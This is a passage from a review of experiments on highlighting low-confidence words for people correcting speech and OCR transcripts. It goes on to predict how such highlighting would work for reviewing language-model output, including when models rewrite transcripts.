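The time per repair is the overhead plus the time each attempt takes, divided by the chance of success to allow for repeated attempts. The overhead is the time people spend planning the repair, choosing a method and getting ready to use it. For handwriting, the overhead was 3.5 seconds, writing and recognising a word took about 4.3 seconds, and 71% of attempts succeeded, which gives 11 seconds per repair. The same calculation gives about 24 seconds for respeaking.

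In their experiment, the average correction by speech and pen took 12.5 seconds without highlighting. If highlighting had saved a full second of searching, that time would have fallen by 8%, but the experiment could detect only a saving of at least about 2.5 seconds, or 20%. Skill at making the repairs mattered more. One experienced user needed less than 9 seconds per correction.

Vertanen and Kristensson excluded the time spent on repairs and still found that underlining saved no time. Participants took 0.7 seconds longer per paragraph with underlining, which could be chance, but is about what one would expect if they read everything and also paused briefly at the red words.

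### Error rate and density of marks

Vertanen and Kristensson suspected that marks become less useful as the WER rises, because more of the text is marked, but the results do not follow that pattern. The only gain in speed came from texts with a WER of 10–19%, with no clear benefit at 6%, 8.5%, 21% or 25%. But this is a poor test, because those texts had planted errors and random highlights.

The quality of the marks did not depend much on the error rate either. In the 2025 test, the five recognisers with a WER of 5–8% marked 52% of their errors on average, as did the four with a WER of 12–24%. A higher WER mainly means more marks on the page.

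The evidence on the density of marks is better because Kuhn and colleagues tested two densities on the same people. Heavier marking weakened people's response to the marks but hardly changed the total share of errors they corrected, so there is no evidence that density affects the quality of the finished transcript.

Underlining worked in 2008 even though it covered about 12% of the words, close to the lower end of the heavy marking in 2025. One possible reason is that a larger share of the marked words were errors. That share was about 43% in 2008 and probably lower in the heavily marked German transcripts, because they had so few errors. The 2008 underlines also varied in darkness, so participants could pay less attention to the pale ones, while the German editor marked every doubtful word the same way.

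Adding more marks can still improve the overall result if people keep using them. Suppose an editor raises its threshold so that it marks 80% of the errors instead of 62%, and the loss on each unmarked error stays at 11 points. The overall result improves as long as the gain on marked errors stays above about 6 points. If people start to ignore the marks, the gain may fall below that, but the loss on unmarked errors should also shrink.

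Nowrin and Vertanen suggest adjusting the threshold to each user. If someone corrects a result that the program had not flagged, the correction shows that the threshold let an error through. This could reduce the problem of choosing one setting for everybody, but the adjustments would depend only on the errors people notice. If marks make people overlook unmarked errors, the program would receive too few of these corrections and overestimate how many errors its marks catch.

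### The next-error command and replay

A command that jumps to the next marked word does not explain the differences well. Endo and colleagues' participants gained nothing further from it, and Suhm and Myers' participants, who also had one, were if anything slower. Such a command saves time by letting people skip the text between the marks, but both groups had to correct every error, so they could not skip that text.

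Colouring the transcript by confidence made no clear difference in Sperber and colleagues' experiment, even though transcribers could replay the recording of every passage. All the passages were doubtful, so the transcribers had reason to listen to every one whatever the colours showed.

Replay might matter more in a full transcript, where marks can show which words are worth listening to. At Valor Miró and colleagues' rate of 1.4 seconds per correct word, checking 100 correct words against the recording takes 140 seconds. Reading the same words silently at 0.25 seconds each, and replaying only 10 marked ones at an assumed 3 seconds each, would take 55 seconds.

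This saves time without leaving any text unread. Silent reading would catch many unmarked errors that make no sense, such as "the second card to turn". It would miss plausible ones, such as "there are signs of cancer" where the doctor said "no signs", unless the editor marked them. Correction would therefore be faster but would miss more of the errors that are hardest to see. None of the experiments in the table measured this trade-off.

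### Who spoke the text

Marks may help people less when they check their own dictation, because they remember what they said. In the 2008 study, participants found 81% of the errors without marks, so even perfect marks could have added only 19 percentage points. Speakers may also know in advance where errors are likely. In Nowrin and Vertanen's read-back experiment, 62% of participants agreed that they could tell from a sentence whether the recogniser would get it wrong.

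The German participants, who corrected someone else's speech, fixed only 47% of the errors when the transcript had no marks. They had far more room to improve, yet marks did not clearly help them. Time pressure and the lack of replay are likely reasons. If "card" is marked as doubtful, the corrector still has to find out that the witness said "car". Unlike the speaker, who may remember the word, they have to guess from the context or listen again.

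Some words remain doubtful even after listening to the audio. Sperber and colleagues cite studies in which professional transcribers disagreed on 2–5% of the words. That is large compared with a WER of 6%, and marking those words more accurately would not settle what the speaker said.

Correcting a transcript of one's own speech therefore differs from correcting someone else's in ways that could affect the results, but the experiments also differed in time pressure, replay and how passages were chosen. None gave people a full transcript of a stranger's speech and free use of the recording while varying only whether doubtful words were marked. Professional transcribers ordinarily work with such transcripts and recordings, and this is where marks could save the most listening.

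## What the results predict for reviewing language-model text

Language models also give a probability to every token they write, so an editor can shade their text just as it shades a transcript. If reviewers respond to the shading as transcript correctors did, the experiments lead to six predictions:

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers who read the whole text finish little or no faster with marks | They finish clearly faster and leave no more errors |
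| They find more of the marked errors | They find just as many of the same errors when the marks are hidden |
| They find fewer of the unmarked errors | They find as many of these as people who see no marks |
| The effect on all errors depends on recall | Marks that catch few errors help as much as marks that catch most |
| They come to ignore heavy marking | Marks on a fifth of the words guide them as well as marks on one word in 25 |
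| They still miss omissions | They notice more missing facts with marks than without |

The prediction about marked errors has the firmest support, from the 2008 underlining experiment. The prediction about unmarked errors is much less certain, because the loss in that experiment could have been due to chance. The prediction about heavy marking rests mainly on the live correction test by Kuhn and colleagues. By the 2008 estimates, marking breaks even at a recall of about one half, but that figure could be quite different for generated text.

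### Checking without a recording or a page

A transcript corrector can settle most doubts by replaying the recording or looking at the page. Some reviewers of generated text have a similar way to check it, such as a translator who has the original text or a programmer who can run the code. But someone reviewing a model's answer to a factual question may have to search for evidence, which can take minutes.

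This makes it more tempting to check only the marked parts. Suppose an answer contains 12 factual claims, 2 of them false, and each takes a minute to look up. If the editor marks 4 claims, including one of the false ones, a reviewer who checks only those finishes in 4 minutes instead of 12 but misses the other false claim. Marks may therefore save a lot of time, but only because people check less, as the Spanish lecturers did.

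Omissions are also harder to define in language-model text than in a transcript, where a dropped "not" is one particular missing word. If a model's answer about a medicine leaves out a dangerous interaction, the text has no gap, and the reviewer has no correct version to compare it with.

Low error rates also make most marks false alarms. In a 1,000-word text with 5 wrong words, confidence scores as good as Amazon's in the 2025 test of nine recognisers would mark about 3 of the errors and about 45 correct words.

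### Token probability and recogniser confidence

A recogniser's score concerns which word the speaker said. A language model's token probability concerns which word is likely to come next, and several words may be equally good. Suppose a model writes this sentence about a bridge that really opened in 1934:

> The bridge opened in 1932 and quickly became the main route into the city.

With invented probabilities, some of its words might look like this:

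| Word | Probability | Main alternatives | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| opened | 0.88 | was 0.07 | Yes |
| 1932 | 0.96 | 1934 0.02 | No |
| quickly | 0.35 | soon 0.33, rapidly 0.20 | Yes |
| main | 0.74 | principal 0.15 | Yes |

With the threshold at 0.70, the editor marks "quickly" and leaves the false date, "1932", unmarked. The three synonyms have a combined probability of 0.88, so there was little uncertainty about the meaning of "quickly". Marking "1932" would require a threshold above 0.96, and the editor would then mark all four words.

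A recogniser rarely has this problem with synonyms, because "quickly" and "soon" sound different. It also has an easier standard to meet, because a transcript that repeats a speaker's wrong date is correct, whereas a generated text with the wrong date is not.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer some support for the example in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. They studied five language models answering competition mathematics and science questions, using four measures of how strongly a model favoured its top choices for each token. Tokens containing digits had higher average certainty than ordinary words in every model. But many digits in a calculation follow from earlier steps, so the result does not show that models are equally certain about false dates.

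Zhou and colleagues also found that later pieces of a word had higher confidence scores than the first. An editor that averages token scores can therefore miss an invented name. If the name's four tokens have probabilities of 0.30, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.97, the mean is 0.80, so a threshold of 0.70 leaves the name unmarked.

A model's certainty was better at showing which questions it tended to get right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, certainty was almost useless for separating them. Recogniser scores similarly describe the quality of a whole transcript better than that of a single word. A reviewer has to find the wrong claim within one answer, which may be harder still.

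Other measures of a model's uncertainty may work better than plain probability. To make their highlights, Sarti and colleagues ran the translation model ten times with random parts switched off and measured how much each token's probability varied. They tested how well this variation identified the passages that at least two of three translators had changed. Its average precision was 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch, compared with about 0.10 and 0.09 for plain probability.

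### When a language model rewrites the transcript

A language model can correct a speech-recognition transcript before a person sees it. In the witness example from the first section, it might change "she did see the second card to turn" to "she did see the second car turn". The word error rate falls from 37.5% to 12.5%, but "not" is still missing. A corrector might have replayed the recording because the original wording was clumsy, but would have no reason to after the change.

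Errors that survive rewriting tend to read fluently because a language model corrects text toward what is likely. It repairs odd wording but tends to leave errors that make sense. It can also turn an obvious error into a plausible one. In an example from Kudryavtsev and colleagues, the speaker said "oxiconazole", an antifungal drug, and Whisper wrote "oxyconosol", which is not a word. Gemini, working without the recording, changed it to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. Both versions count as one error in the word error rate, but the second is far easier to overlook.

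Their character counts suggest that this was not an isolated case. On Russian science sentences read by a synthetic voice, rewriting without the audio lowered the recogniser's word error rate from 3.8% to 3.3% but raised its character error rate from 0.8% to 1.2%. The model left fewer wrong words, but those words were further from the right ones. The two sets of sentences differed slightly, so the comparison is approximate.

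Total error rates can also hide new mistakes. On English medical dictation, rewriting Whisper's text without the audio hardly changed the word error rate, yet it introduced errors into 14% of the sentences that had been correct. Some of these errors were only differences in spelling convention, such as "post operative" for "postoperative".

#### What happens to the recogniser's scores

A recogniser's confidence score applies to the word it wrote, so it may mislead once a language model has replaced that word. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of people whose speech was affected by conditions such as Parkinson's disease. In one sentence the recogniser correctly wrote "teased" with a score of 0.99, and a language model changed it to "asked". If an editor copied the old score to the new word,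 it would show this error as almost certainly right. In another example, the recogniser wrote "rafelles" with a score of 0.61, and the correct word was "refills". Copying that score after the correction would flag the correct word as a possible error.

Sometimes the recogniser has no score for the new word. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) shows that language models correcting West Frisian transcripts could write words that were in none of the recogniser's five best versions. One model, Qwen3, had a word error rate of 13.8–14.4% when it wrote its own version, compared with 14.7% when it had to choose one of the five.

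An editor could use the language model's own confidence instead. The method in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) keeps a correction if the model is more confident in it than in the original. But a model can be more confident in a fluent mistake than in an unusual phrase that the speaker used.

The recogniser's scores are more useful before rewriting. Hernandez and colleagues trained a Llama model on 130,000 pairs of recognised and correct sentences, with and without a score beside each word. These are the word error rates on new speakers:

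| Recordings | Recogniser | Rewritten without scores | Rewritten with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that many speakers read | 15.6% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Personal commands and spontaneous speech | 9.9% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| TORGO, a separate collection | 10.8% | 20.0% | 10.6% |

Both versions did very well on sentences that many speakers read aloud, probably because much of that material was in the model's training data. On the other recordings, the scores mainly kept the model from making the transcript worse, and the improvement over the recogniser's own text was small.

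Peng and colleagues let a language model edit only the words that their detectors had flagged. They warn that the model may therefore miss unflagged errors, as a person who checks only marked words would.

An editor could also mark every word that the language model changed. This would point the corrector to "asked" and "oxycontin", but not to the missing "not" in the witness's sentence, because the model didn't change that sentence.

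#### Scanned documents

Rewriting can greatly improve OCR text. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that corrected OCR text from old newspapers and books without seeing the page images. The best system cut the character error rate, ignoring capitals and punctuation, from 2.26% to 0.50%. On the cleanest set of pages, the rate fell only from 0.40% to 0.29%.

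Another measure is the share of texts that improved minus the share that got worse. The best system scored 0.90, so at most 5% of its texts got worse. A smaller model without special training scored about 0.60 on French texts, yet its overall error rate was slightly higher than before correction. It improved most of the texts but must have badly damaged a few.

Results elsewhere vary with the material and how errors are counted. In *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025), GPT-4o removed 58% of the character errors from English texts, but only 35% when modernised spellings counted as errors. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) found no systematic improvement, partly because the language models modernised spelling and punctuation and made up corrections.

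Backer and Hyman (2025), in *Bootstrapping AI*, argue that historians are used to gaps in their sources but cannot tolerate fabrication. When they used GPT-4o to correct OCR text from 1,000 letters of the American union leader Samuel Gompers, the average word error rate fell from 35.6% to 20.3%, and the median from 23.9% to 7.6%. The average remained much higher than the median because some letters were still full of errors, and readers can no longer rely on garbled text to identify those letters.

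### User studies of highlighted model output

Few studies of highlighted model output compare how many unmarked errors people find with and without the marks.

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) reports the clearest gain on marked errors. In its second experiment, 120 people used GPT-3 to compare the cargo space and length of two cars. For two of the three groups, the program coloured a measurement red if its token probability was 50% or less. In a task where the first answer often contained a wrong number, 53–58% of the people who saw colours chose the right car, compared with 26% of those who didn't. They did better mainly by asking again, which took extra time. The researchers had made sure that the wrong numbers had low probabilities and that later answers were reliable, so the experiment did not test how people handle unmarked errors. Colouring only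 numbers also avoided false alarms on harmless synonyms.

**Code completions.** Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers faulty code to correct, with a limit of 10 minutes per task. One version highlighted tokens with low probability. Another highlighted tokens that at least four of six other programmers had changed in the same code, which made it almost an answer key. Both highlighted about the same amount of text:

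| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens edited | – | 26% | 65% |
| The same tokens edited without highlights | – | 23% | 47% |

The low-probability highlights often fell on correct code, such as the start of a function, and missed obvious errors. One participant called them "noise" and ignored them. The other highlights drew many more edits, which fits the prediction about marked errors. Participants also worked significantly faster with them than with the low-probability highlights, but not quite significantly faster than with no highlights (*p* = .066). This is a possible exception to the prediction about speed, but it required marks far better than a model's own probabilities.

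Vasconcelos and colleagues did not count unmarked errors separately. Judging by their averages, programmers changed about 13% of the unmarked tokens with or without the likely-edit highlights, so there is no sign that the highlights made them neglect unmarked code. But many edits were not corrections, and these highlights left few errors unmarked. In one task, deleting the single highlighted character made the code pass every test but left it wrong in a special case. Three of nine people with these highlights submitted that version, compared with two of eleven without highlights. These numbers are too small to show a difference.

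Sarti and colleagues' study of machine translation comes closest to measuring how often people correct unmarked errors. Highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty covered all 13 planted errors and raised the share corrected from 44% to 60%, in line with the prediction about marked errors. Highlights from a separate error detector missed three of the planted errors in both languages. All six translators without highlights corrected one of these, an added phrase, but only three of the six with highlights did. Translators corrected the other two, both wrong acronyms, slightly more often with highlights, but three errors are too few to settle how highlighting affects the correction of unmarked errors.

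The same experiment provides rare data on omissions, because other translators checked a sample of the finished texts. Their average counts, added across both languages, were about 6 omissions in the machine translation, about 2 after editing without highlights, and between 4 and 9 after editing with them. This fits the prediction that marks do not help with omissions, but the numbers are small. The highest count also exceeds the original 6, so either some translators introduced omissions or the checkers applied different standards.

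The statistical analysis linked highlights to faster work in Italian, but editing took longer when more of the text was highlighted. Some translators noticed that the highlights had missed errors and went back to checking every sentence, which would keep them from neglecting the unmarked text.

Highlights can also mark supporting facts instead of doubtful words. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights on the facts that a model's answer drew from the question. People judged the answers about 15 seconds faster, but were also more likely to accept them. The faster judgments do not contradict the prediction about doubtful words, because these highlights help readers find the evidence for an answer. The study measured accuracy on right and wrong answers, but not separately for marked and unmarked errors.

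*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports the newest of these experiments. In it, 192 people answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model that was wrong on half of them. One group saw each word shaded by its token probability and agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw no uncertainty information. The group with shading was no faster, and about 65% of its answers were right, about the same as without shading.

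This supports the prediction about speed and shows that shading can increase trust without improving judgement. The unshaded words may have looked more reliable, but Villavicencio and colleagues did not record whether the wrong claims were shaded. A different display, which scored each step of the model's reasoning, did reduce outside checking. People using it opened a source link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without scores, and their answers were no more accurate.
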